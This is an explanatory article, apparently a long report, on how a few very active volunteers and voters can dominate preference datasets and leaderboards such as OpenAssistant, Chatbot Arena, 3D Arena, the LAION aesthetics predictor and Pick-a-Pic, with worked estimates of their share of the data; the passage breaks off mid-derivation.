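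Some of the most productive accounts may not have written their own text. The guidelines banned answers copied from ChatGPT, and the project searched for telltale phrases, removed the messages it found and banned the users responsible. Kilcher and colleagues still warn that some generated text may remain and that some users may have automated their entries. If so, some of the text credited to a prolific contributor would reflect a chatbot's writing patterns.

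Most of what is known about the volunteers comes from a survey answered by 270 of them, or about 2%. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The project announced the survey on its Discord server, which reached people who were active there at the time, and Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. Over 95% of respondents were glad they had taken part, but people who tried the site once and disliked it were unlikely to have been asked.

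The sample is biased as a picture of all the volunteers, but it may better represent the people behind the ratings, because active people supplied more of them. The paper doesn't break down the answers by how much each person contributed, so readers can't check whether the busiest volunteers were younger, more often male or different in any other way.

### Which identities the public files contain

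Outsiders need to know who contributed what before they can limit or reweight each person's influence. The OpenAssistant page for the first release lists the fields that accompany each message, and the second release has the same fields.

| Contribution | What the public files contain | Can an outsider group it by person? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or reply | An identifier for the author | Yes |
| Quality label | The average value and the number of labels | No |
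| Ranking | The reply's position in the merged order | No |

Anyone can therefore calculate the top share, the Gini coefficient or the effective number of contributors for the messages. The calculation should exclude the 8,576 messages written by language models in the first release, because these can also carry a user identifier, as an example on the dataset page shows. The result would describe only the people who wrote messages.

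Averaging the labels hides how much reviewers disagreed. In the same example, three people gave a message an average quality of 0.416. If the five steps of the scale are stored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, four different sets of ratings would produce that average. They range from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, where the reviewers nearly agree, to 0, 0.25 and 1, where one reviewer gave the message the highest rating and another gave it the lowest.

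The OpenAssistant files have no field for the ranker and only one position per reply, so individual rankers' contributions can't be recovered from them. *Data Schemas*, the project's design document for developers, doesn't include a field for the ranker either. It defines a ranking example as a conversation followed by a list of replies in decreasing order of preference. The project must have kept track of who completed which tasks, at least well enough to award points.

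As a result, outsiders cannot cap or weight each contributor's rankings in OpenAssistant. They can cap or weight each contributor's messages, which would be useful when training a model to imitate the answers. They could also limit how many comparisons include any one author's replies. That would keep the reward model from being trained on too much of one person's writing, but the same unidentified rankers would still decide which reply was better.

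OpenAssistant is one of the few open datasets whose makers warned about heavy contributors, but outsiders can't use its files to measure or correct the problem in the rankings, where it affects the reward model most directly. Publishing a random code for the person behind each ranking would have made this possible, and the files already include such codes for message authors. It would also have made the volunteers easier to profile, since a code that links hundreds of someone's choices can reveal a good deal about them.

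### Dolly, Aya and a prompt-rating drive

Databricks, a data-software company, asked its staff to write a dataset for its language model Dolly 2.0. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi described a "gamified" process that encouraged employees to submit examples and improve those of their colleagues. It produced about 15,000 prompt-response pairs. Ghodsi spoke of close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries, and acknowledged that they were mostly male and worked for a tech company.

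If all 5,000 Databricks employees contributed to Dolly, each wrote three pairs on average. The data doesn't show how many did. TensorFlow's *databricks_dolly* page credits "thousands of Databricks employees", and the *Dataset Card for "dolly-15k"*, which describes a copy of the release, lists only the instruction, any background text, the response and a category. The employees who wrote the pairs are anonymous, so Dolly gives outsiders less information about its contributors than OpenAssistant does.

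The text may contain traces of prolific writers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, found that Dolly's most common nouns appear mainly with one or two verbs, and suggested that individual annotators' writing habits may contribute to this. They also found an oddly frequent phrase about identifying which instrument is a string instrument. One employee reusing an easy formula many times would produce this kind of pattern, but so would many employees copying a popular example. Dolly contains responses to imitate and no rankings, so a heavy contributor affects a model's style and subject matter more than what it learns about people's preferences.

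Aya, a dataset from the AI company Cohere, also consists of prompts and responses, which people annotated in 71 languages. A Hugging Face post proposed turning it into preference data by having one language model write a second response to each prompt and another judge which response was better. Volunteers could then check the results. Under that plan, a heavy contributor to Aya would supply many of the human responses, while a language model would first judge each pair.

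Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, also ran a public rating drive in early 2024 with Argilla, which makes labelling software. Anyone with a free account could rate the quality of prompts. Hugging Face (2024) reported 2,796 rated prompts from 158 people in the first few days, an average of about 18 each. Hugging Face's *Data is better together* (2024) later reported over 11,000 ratings from 350 people, an average of about 31 each. The project's page, Data Is Better Together, later gave a total of over 385 contributors.

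The average rose even though the number of contributors more than doubled, so either the later contributors were more active or some of the early ones kept contributing. The announcements give only totals, which aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The drive had fewer people judge each item than OpenAssistant did. Its first dataset contains 10,000 rated prompts but only slightly more than 11,000 ratings, so roughly nine prompts in ten had a single rating. An enthusiast who rated 1,000 prompts would have single-handedly determined the scores of nearly 900 or more, whereas each OpenAssistant ranking needed two other people. A project with a fixed amount of volunteer time has to choose between rating more items once and rating fewer items several times, and the first choice gives its busiest members more control over the result.

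## Chatbot Arena and other public voting sites

On Chatbot Arena, one person also judges each comparison, normally the person who wrote the prompt. The research group LMSYS opened the site in April 2023. The site later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena and ranks image, video and coding models as well as chatbots.

### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't affect the ranking, and people may submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

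The site draws a new pair of models after each vote, so voters can't choose which ones to judge. This limits a heavy voter's influence on any particular model. If 50 models appeared equally often, each would be in 4% of the comparisons, and someone who voted 500 times would judge a given model about 20 times. The site's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking, so those 20 would be at most 2% of a ranked model's total. But random pairing doesn't limit the effect of a preference that applies to every model, since a voter who likes long answers can favour the longer one in all 500 comparisons.

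The operators turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, plus one correction. They don't show every pair of models equally often. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a method that favours pairs whose outcome is still uncertain. To keep frequent pairs from dominating, the fitting procedure maximises

the sum, over all votes, of (1 / P(pair)) × log P(winner preferred to loser)

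where P(pair) is the probability that the site showed those two models. If model X meets Y in 10% of comparisons and Z in 1%, each vote between X and Z counts ten times as much as a vote between X and Y.

As in pooled training, the sum does not take into account who cast each vote. Since the site assigns pairs at random, frequent and occasional voters get roughly the same mix of weights, so a person who casts 1% of the votes has about 1% of the total weight.

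Arena also publishes a confidence interval for each score, and ranks one model below another only if their intervals don't overlap. As Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, the usual way of calculating such intervals assumes that votes are independent, even though one person may judge many prompts. A hundred votes from one person with a fixed taste contain less information than one vote each from a hundred people, so if a few people cast many of the votes, the intervals are probably too narrow.

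### An average of 2.7 votes per person

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. Most of these users were probably casual visitors, but the average would be the same if a small group had supplied most of the votes. For example, if 89,051 users had voted exactly once, the other 1,000 would have cast about 154 votes each, and about 1% of the users would have supplied 63% of the data.

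Some people voted far more often than average. To test a method for detecting suspicious voters, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 25 ordinary users who had each voted at least 50 times. They don't report how many such users there were.

### Under 1% of users gave about a fifth of the 2023 release

The best public evidence comes from LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, which contains about 33,000 conversations from the site's first months, April to June 2023, each with a vote and an anonymised user code. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used this release to compare individual users' model rankings with the overall one. This required users with enough votes to rank models, and 115 of the 13,383 users had taken part in at least 25 comparisons. These 115 had written an average of 59 distinct queries each, ranging from 25 to 380.

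The top share follows from these figures:

- 115 / 13,383 = 0.9% of users
- 115 × 59 = 6,785 queries
- 6,785 / 33,000 = 21% of the conversations

The remaining 13,268 users supplied about two conversations each.

This is approximate because it uses distinct queries in place of votes. Someone who put the same question to several pairs of models would have more votes than distinct queries, while someone who asked follow-up questions could have fewer votes, depending on how Gârbacea and colleagues counted the follow-ups. The smallest number of queries, 25, equals the minimum number of comparisons, which suggests the two counts are close.

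The published spread also gives a rough effective number of contributors. The standard deviation among the 115 was 56.6 queries, so their squared counts sum to about 115 × (59² + 56.6²), or 769,000. The other contributors add between 52,000, if they all gave the same number of queries, and 337,000, if some stopped just short of 25 and the rest gave one each. Dividing 33,000² by the combined sum of squares gives an effective number between about 1,000 and 1,300.

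That is a small fraction of 13,383, but large compared with other datasets. Persian Common Voice had an effective number of 70. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from 143 people in an early preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, so its effective number cannot exceed 143. The most active person accounts for only slightly more than 1% of the Arena release.

Votes on the early site were also less concentrated than answers on Stack Overflow, where the top 1% of posters wrote half the answers. One likely reason is that the release covers only about three months, which gave regulars little time to accumulate votes. Another is that the user codes come from network addresses, so one regular can be counted as several voters. The busiest 1% could therefore have cast more than the measured fifth of votes, and the 2023 figure may not hold for the much larger site of 2026.

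### Later releases omit the voter

In July 2025 the company released about 140,000 more votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that this release doesn't identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes. The paper therefore treats each vote as a separate user. Without voter identities, nobody can calculate what share of these votes came from the most active people.

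The dataset contains a partial substitute for voter identifiers. LMArena groups votes from one continuous conversation into an "evaluation session" and numbers them in order. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* assumes that all votes in a session generally come from one person. For its statistics on data from the redesigned website, the company counted only the first vote in each session so that long sessions would not be over-represented. Arena (2025) identifies vote order within a session as a main contributor to changes in the models' scores.

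Outsiders could use the sessions to measure how unevenly votes are spread across conversations, but they could not tell whether 50 sessions came from 50 people or from one person who visited 50 times.

The older vote log that Chen and colleagues studied is more useful here because it includes a code for each network address, so an outsider could calculate the same measures from it as from the 2023 release.

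The newer releases are also small samples. Sacra's investor research piece *Arena owns model feedback loop* puts the total at 82 million votes by June 2026, which would make the July 2025 release less than 0.2% of it. Arena has since released the full history of its published rankings, which is useful for following the models' scores over time but doesn't show how many votes each person cast.

### Does any rule correct for how often a person votes?

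Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the method since July 2025. Four of them could affect people who vote a lot.

| Change | What it acts on | Effect on a frequent voter |
|---|---|---|
| Improved reweighting (July 2025) | Pairings that appear more or less often | None on average |
| Removal of duplicates (July 2025) | The most common 0.5% of prompts | Discards many votes on stock prompts, but keeps votes on varied ones |
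| Filter for anomalous voters (September 2025) | People whose votes look arbitrary | Removes their votes, but leaves other frequent voters at full weight |
| Author-only voting on videos (March 2026) | Who may judge a video | Makes the person who wrote the prompt its only judge |

None of these changes gives a person's hundredth vote less weight than their first. The duplicate rule, which discards about 10% of all votes, comes closest because it would catch someone who typed "hi" a hundred times. But it counts repeated prompts regardless of who typed them, so it also discards votes from many separate visitors who typed the same greeting.

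When video voting took place on the chat platform Discord, other members could vote on the same pair of videos. Since the site moved video voting off Discord, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the results, which may have increased the influence of the users who write the most prompts.

LMArena has also published its ranking code, *Arena-Rank*. Its example loads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. Without information about who voted, the program can't adjust for individual voters. The company filters votes before ranking them and could in principle limit each person's votes at that stage. Neither its policy nor its changelog mentions such a limit, and the FAQ encourages people to keep voting.

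The filter for anomalous voters is the only one of these rules that looks at a person's whole record. Arena doesn't publish its formula, but Chiang and colleagues describe an earlier version. For each vote, they calculate the share of past votes on the same pair that were at least as favourable to the second model. If 20% of earlier voters preferred the second model, another vote for it gets a value p of about 0.2. They then combine a person's votes:

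M = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pⱼ)

and flag the person if M exceeds a cut-off that rises with the number of votes, j. They check this at five random points in the first hundred votes, so that nobody can plan around it.

Suppose someone always votes for the second model in pairs where 80% of people reject it. At the stricter of the two settings Chiang and colleagues tried, the person's total after ten votes is 32.2, just below the cut-off of 35.0. After twenty votes it is 64.4, above the cut-off of 60.4. Twenty people who each cast one such vote would all pass. The method is more likely to flag frequent voters than occasional ones, but only if their choices are very unusual.

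The detection method would miss a milder preference. When two models are evenly matched, the p-value is about 0.5 and each vote adds at most 1.4 to the total, while the cut-off rises by more than 2 per vote. Someone who always picked the longer of two equally popular answers would therefore never be flagged, however many votes they cast. In a trial on 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary frequent voters, the method caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. It is designed to catch careless or dishonest voting, and most heavy contributors probably vote carefully and honestly.

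### Votes from ordinary chats

Arena also lets people chat with a single model of their choice. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and since 12 May 2026 the resulting votes have counted towards the rankings. The company decided to add the earlier votes, from March to May, gradually. It says the change brings in many more votes per day, with longer and harder prompts and more coding.

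This change could make the voters more varied, because it reaches people who came for an answer rather than to judge models. It could also give the site's heaviest users more votes. If Arena selects sessions at random, someone who opens 200 chats will get about 20 comparisons, while someone who opens one will usually get none. People can skip the vote, and those who vote may again be the most committed. Arena hasn't published the number of votes per person before and after the change, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

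Arena checked the new votes for other biases and found that people favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the one the person had been chatting with. It added a term for each effect to the Bradley–Terry model to separate these biases from the models' quality. It announced no similar term for frequent voters.

### AutoEvals: a reward model that votes

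On 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company launched AutoEvals, which ranks new models without waiting for people to vote. Arena first trains a reward model on millions of its users' comparisons. It then takes four steps for each new model:

1. It samples real prompts and the answers that other models gave to them.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
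4. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

The result is ready in under an hour. Arena labels it "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

AutoEvals let past votes affect the scores of models the voters never saw. On the original leaderboard, a voter who prefers long answers affects only the scores of models in their own comparisons and models linked to those through other votes. A reward model can learn the preference for length and apply it to every later model it scores. With millions of comparisons in the training data, one person's share is likely to be tiny, but a few thousand regular voters with similar tastes could still make a difference.

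Arena tested AutoEvals by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score models released later. These scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, the reward model ranked the better one higher over 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that AutoEvals can predict Arena's rankings.

If the same regulars supply many of the training votes and many of the live votes, the reward model's scores and the live scores will both reflect their taste and agree with each other, even if the rankings don't represent all of Arena's users equally. A better test would compare the reward model's accuracy for frequent and occasional voters, but Arena doesn't report accuracy for each group. It does acknowledge that users value different qualities and that this makes training harder.

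### Does 3D Arena have "super voters"?

3D Arena, a site on Hugging Face, applies the same idea to software that turns a picture into a three-dimensional object. Visitors rotate two anonymous objects and vote for the better one. They must log in, so voters are identified by account rather than network address. Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users and, unusually, publishes a breakdown of how many votes people cast.

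| Votes per user | Share of users | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 61.6% | 4,987 |
| 11–50 | 34.7% | 2,809 |
| More than 50 | 3.7% | 300 |

Ebert concludes that engagement on the site is broad, not concentrated among a few "super voters". But these figures are shares of users, and concentration depends on shares of votes.

The 300 most active people supplied between 12% and 66% of all votes. The minimum is 15,300 votes, because each of them cast at least 51. The maximum assumes that everyone else voted as little as the table allows. The 2,809 people in the middle group would then have cast 11 votes each, or 30,899 in total. Ebert gives a median of 8 votes, so some of the 4,987 people in the lowest group must have cast at least 8, which puts that group's total at about 11,560 or more. That leaves up to 80,784 votes for the top 300.

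The published figures are therefore compatible with votes being spread fairly evenly across users or with 3.7% of users casting two thirds of them. The true distribution is probably somewhere between. If the lowest group averaged 5 votes and the middle group 22, the top 300 users would have cast about 120 votes each, or about 30% of the total. The mean of 15.2 votes, nearly twice the median, also suggests a long tail. Readers could calculate the exact share if the site also published the total cast by people with more than 50 votes.

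A small group of heavy voters could explain some of 3D Arena's findings more easily than others. Ebert reports that Gaussian splats, objects made of coloured blobs that look bright on screen, scored 16.6 Elo points higher than conventional meshes, which means a 52.4% chance of winning. If the top 300 voters cast 30% of the votes and chose splats 58% of the time, they could produce the whole gap even if everyone else was indifferent. Textured objects led untextured ones by 144 points, or a 70% chance of winning. The top 300 could not produce that gap alone with 30% of the votes, because even if they always chose textured objects, those objects would win only 65% of the time if everyone else was indifferent.

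Ebert's fraud check can't rule out the first possibility, because it compares each person's votes with the consensus and flags only extreme departures. It flagged 31 accounts, but it would miss a frequent voter with a moderate preference for splats.

### How two votes can change the winner

Huang and colleagues found that changing the top model in a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes required deleting only two votes, or 0.003%.

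The top two models were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. In both deleted votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. The paper is inconsistent about which was originally first, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second place.

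Trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long. Huang and colleagues instead used an approximation to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and refitted the ranking to confirm the change. For a single vote, the effect on a model's score is roughly

(result − p) / (sum of p × (1 − p) over all the model's comparisons)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the model's predicted chance of winning. A surprising loss therefore has the largest effect. Suppose a model has taken part in 5,000 comparisons, with an average p × (1 − p) of 0.2, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1,000. Deleting a loss in a comparison it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by 0.95/1,000, or about 0.17 points on the Elo scale. Two such deletions add a third of a point.

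Two votes can change the winner only if the leading models are almost tied. When Huang and colleagues removed one of the two GPT-4 versions from the data, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. After they removed the models ranked second to fifth, they had to delete 63.

The two votes were also the worst possible ones to remove. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. Arena's margins of error make the ranking more stable, because nearly tied models share a rank. Changing the group in first place took 29 deletions, still only 0.05% of the votes.

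Other public voting sites were somewhat more stable. The leader changed after 28 deletions out of 29,845 votes on Arena's site for models that interpret images, and after 18 out of 10,501 on its site for web design. The most stable ranking came from MT-bench, where mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 prepared questions. Changing its leader took 92 deletions out of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and carefully designed questions probably helped, but MT-bench also compared only six models.

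Huang and colleagues selected votes by their effect on the ranking, regardless of who cast them, so their result doesn't show that heavy contributors decided the ranking. One person's votes are neither a random sample nor the set that would change the ranking most. Two decisive votes could easily have come from one frequent voter or from two people who each visited once. When models are this close, it makes little practical difference which one ranks first.

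A preference shared by frequent voters could have a much larger effect. In the 2023 release, the busiest users cast a fifth of the votes. Suppose a group that size prefers one of two models 60% of the time, while the other voters are evenly split. That model would win 52% of the comparisons overall and lead by 14 points, about 40 times the change from deleting two votes in the example above.

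## The LAION aesthetics predictor: a few volunteers' taste in image generation

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small model that estimates how much people would like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. In 2022 LAION used it to select images from a huge web collection, and the team behind Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, trained their model on the selection. The predictor is a reward model, except that it learns from absolute ratings instead of comparisons. About a third of its training images came from a project in which 50 volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings.

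### From a rating to a training set

The predictor doesn't work on the picture directly. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what it shows and how it looks. The predictor multiplies each number e by a weight w and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

Training adjusts the weights until the scores are close to people's ratings. Similar pictures have similar embeddings, so a rating of one castle picture also affects the scores of other castle pictures.

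LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built two versions of the predictor. According to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), the first was trained on 5,000 ratings and the second on a much larger mixture of data. LAION ran the second version on 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The Stable Diffusion team used the 600 million images that scored at least 5, so the predictor had removed about three quarters of the candidates. A cut-off of 6 would have left only 2% of those images.

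Developers kept using the predictor long after that. *HiDream-I1* (2025) describes an image generator whose makers discarded training images that scored too low on LAION's aesthetic model. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, still report its score as one of four general measures of image quality.

### Three sources of ratings

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how LAION made the second version. They used blog posts, code, datasets and an unlisted YouTube video they found through LAION's Discord server. The training data came from three places.

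| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Who rated | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) is a 2012 research dataset of photographs and votes from the contest site dpchallenge.com. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from a Discord bot that let volunteers generate pictures and rate them. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings, which suggests that more than a third of the images were never rated. LAION-Logos was meant to help the predictor judge pictures containing text. Schuhmann's announcement says it has 15,000 logos. Taylor and colleagues found more but don't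 explain the difference.

Multiplying the number of images by the mean number of ratings per image gives about 54 million ratings for AVA and 215,000 for the other two sources together. Those two sources supplied 0.4% of the ratings but 40% of the images. Because LAION trained on each image's average rating, an AVA vote was about 1/210 of a training example, while a Simulacra rating was usually a whole one. One Simulacra rating counted about 175 times as much as one AVA vote. If the 50 busiest Simulacra volunteers' share of the images matched their share of the ratings, they determined about 30% of all the predictor's training examples.

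AVA also has heavy raters. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp found that the top 50 reviewers on dpchallenge.com had written more than 7.5 million reviews, an average of 150,000 each. But even if all 50 had voted once on every AVA photograph, they would have supplied only 24% of the votes behind a typical photograph's average score.

### A small pool and an unequal one

The 50 busiest Simulacra volunteers averaged about 3,100 ratings each, and the other 244 averaged about 90. The effective number of contributors was at most 65, which assumes the 50 all rated equally often. It was probably lower, since the project warned that a "handful of users" gave most of the ratings (quoted by Buschek and Thorp).

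Simulacra's inequality was fairly normal for volunteer work, but its pool of raters was unusually small. The 50 busiest raters made up 17% of the 294 people who took part. On Zooniverse, the top 10% of users in a project supplied 79% of the classifications on average. If the 13,383 users in the 2023 Chatbot Arena release had divided their work as Simulacra's raters did, nearly 2,300 people would have done the share that 50 did in Simulacra.

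Sharing the work equally would have raised Simulacra's effective number to 294, with about 600 ratings from each person. That would have been a real improvement, but all 294 people would still have come from the same AI-art communities. Even with equal sharing, LAION-Logos could not have had an effective number above 18.

Figures from Taylor and colleagues show that most images in Simulacra and LAION-Logos had only one rater, and it wasn't the same rater each time. Their statement that a single person chose a majority of the ratings in these datasets is easy to misread as meaning that one person rated most of the images.

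### What a single rating measures

A picture's rating reflects how appealing most people find it, the rater's own taste, and some day-to-day inconsistency. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, separated these parts by having 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 faces twice, a week apart. Half the women rated by their own taste, and the other half guessed what people in general would like.

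Among those who followed their own taste, shared opinions about the paintings explained 15.9% of the variation in ratings, while individual liking for particular paintings explained 46.5%. For faces, the figures were 44.7% and 25.7%.

Averaging the ratings of k people keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest:

shared fraction = S / (S + R/k)

For the paintings, S (the shared variation) is 0.46 and R (nearly everything else) is 2.41. The shared fraction is 16% with one rater, 36% with three and 98% with 210. People agree more about everyday photographs. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, individuals' beauty ratings of such photographs had an average correlation of 0.40, which means a shared fraction of about 40% with one rater. Simulacra's generated pictures may lie between photographs and abstract art.

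One rating per image would do little harm if a different person had rated each image. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of dragons, each rated by a different person. Any one rating is unreliable, but the predictor is fitted to all of them, so the raters' personal tastes mostly cancel out and the predictor scores dragons roughly as the crowd would.

If one volunteer who loves dragons rated 600 of the 1,000 dragon pictures and gave each two points more than other people would have, the average dragon rating would rise by 1.2 points, because none of those 600 pictures has a second rating to offset the first. With 210 voters per picture, as in AVA, the same volunteer would raise the average by less than 0.01 points. The distortion comes from the combination of single ratings and a few very active raters, both of which were present in Simulacra.

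### What the audit found

Taylor and colleagues tested the finished predictor on three collections. For LAION, they compared the captions of images scoring above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, to see which words appeared more often than expected by chance. They then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopaedia of mostly modern Western art.

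Captions mentioning women, Christians or Hindus were over-represented among the top LAION images, and captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were under-represented. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of these images' captions, "gay" in 102 and "lesbian" in 20.

The art collections gave starker results.

| Group | Images | Scored 6.5 or higher | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
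| Met: European paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Met: Asian art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| Met: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Met: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Met: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 5.97 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 4.94 |
| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 7.09 |
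| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 5.51 |
| WikiArt: Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |

Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese landscape artists, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. On WikiArt, the predictor gave its highest scores to realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits. It rated Cortès, who painted Paris streets, far higher than Picasso.

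Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces a Western, realist and male way of looking at art. The evidence for realism is strong, but the evidence for a Western bias is harder to interpret because many of the museum's non-Western images show objects such as vessels and carvings. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap between Western and non-Western art.

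The 6.5 cut-off is also much stricter than Stable Diffusion's. But the median score was below 5 in 15 of the museum's 19 departments and among WikiArt's abstract paintings, so at least half the images in each of those groups would have failed Stable Diffusion's cut-off too.

### Did the busiest volunteers cause these preferences?

The audit found a preference for realistic landscapes and portraits, which doesn't look much like the taste of Simulacra's volunteers. Simulacra's documentation describes them as mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, and warns that their ratings will lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy" and "esoteric". Such people would probably like Dalí's melting clocks at least as much as Cortès's boulevards. The preference for realism seems more typical of amateur photographers, and AVA supplied 60% of the training images. Taylor and colleagues suggest that AVA's photographs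 may explain the high scores for realism.

AVA's votes also measured something different from the other ratings. Members of dpchallenge.com judged how good a photograph was as an entry in a themed contest, and photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. LAION merged these votes with ratings of how much people liked an image.

Schuhmann's own taste also shaped the predictor, and no volunteer had as much control over the result. More complex models predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but Schuhmann chose the simple linear one because its top-ranked images looked better. Schuhmann explained in the video that including each dataset once, without giving any extra weight, was also a matter of "subjective taste".

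Measuring the influence of the 50 busiest volunteers would require retraining the predictor without their ratings and counting how many images moved across the cut-off of 5, but nobody has published such a test. Reproducing the original training exactly may be difficult because Schuhmann could no longer find the code that prepared the data.

The closest thing to a test of the raters' influence is a comparison of the predictor's first two versions, because the first learned only from Simulacra ratings and the second also used AVA's. LAION counted 8 million images scoring above 8 with the first version, but only 625,000 scoring 6.5 or higher with the second. The choice of ratings clearly has a large effect on the scores. But the second version's scores could be lower simply because AVA's voters were stricter, in which case the two versions might still rank the images similarly.

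Critics disagree about the remedy. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, wants ratings from a much wider range of people, including those who don't use computers. Taylor and colleagues think any single score for beauty will be deeply flawed, and prefer measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is. More raters would reduce the influence of any one person, but a single average score would still hide differences in taste.

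### How Pick-a-Pic limited its users

Pick-a-Pic, a later dataset of image preferences, had many more contributors. Users of its website typed a prompt, saw two generated images and chose the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the loser. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) report 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users, an average of about 152 each. They trained on a version with 583,747 judgements from 4,375 users.

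They took three steps that affect heavy users:

- They limited each user to 1,000 interactions, as one of several quality controls, but raised the limit periodically.
- They built the validation and test sets from 1,000 prompts by 1,000 different users, with one judgement per prompt, so no user could dominate the accuracy figures.
- In training, they gave each judgement a weight inversely proportional to the number of judgements on the same prompt.

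If the limit had stayed at 1,000, nobody could have supplied more than 0.17% of the training data, and the effective number of contributors would have been at least 584. Kirstain and colleagues don't report the final limit or the share of judgements from the busiest users, so the actual effective number could be lower.

The weighting is applied per prompt rather than per person, but it still limits some heavy users' influence. Someone who makes 1,000 judgements on a single prompt gets the same total weight as someone who makes one, while someone who spreads 1,000 judgements over 200 prompts that nobody else used gets 200 times as much.

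Kirstain and colleagues also tested LAION's predictor on Pick-a-Pic. It scored 56.8%, no better than random guessing, which scores above 50% because of how the test treats ties. PickScore, the model they trained on the dataset, scored 70.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to the predictor, which scores images without using the prompt, while users may have chosen the image that fitted their prompt better. But the predictor also did badly when people rated only aesthetic quality. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15 such ratings for each of 5,077 recent AI images. The predictor matched a person's ratings on which of two images was better 51% of the time.

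Pick-a-Pic also offers some evidence that active users differ in taste. Bai and colleagues studied 631 users who had each made more than 60 judgements. A model with separate weights for each user predicted their choices with about 77% accuracy, 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points better than a model with one set of weights for everyone. If Simulacra's 50 busiest volunteers differed as much from one another, some of their preferences would have cancelled out in training.

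## How many ratings from one person move a reward model

A heavy contributor's effect depends on their share of the ratings and on how much their taste differs from everyone else's. The easiest case to work out is many people judging the same two answers, one long and one short.

### Pooled training fits an average over ratings

Let d be the long answer's score minus the short answer's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that someone chooses the long answer is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If a fraction p of the ratings favour the long answer, training maximises

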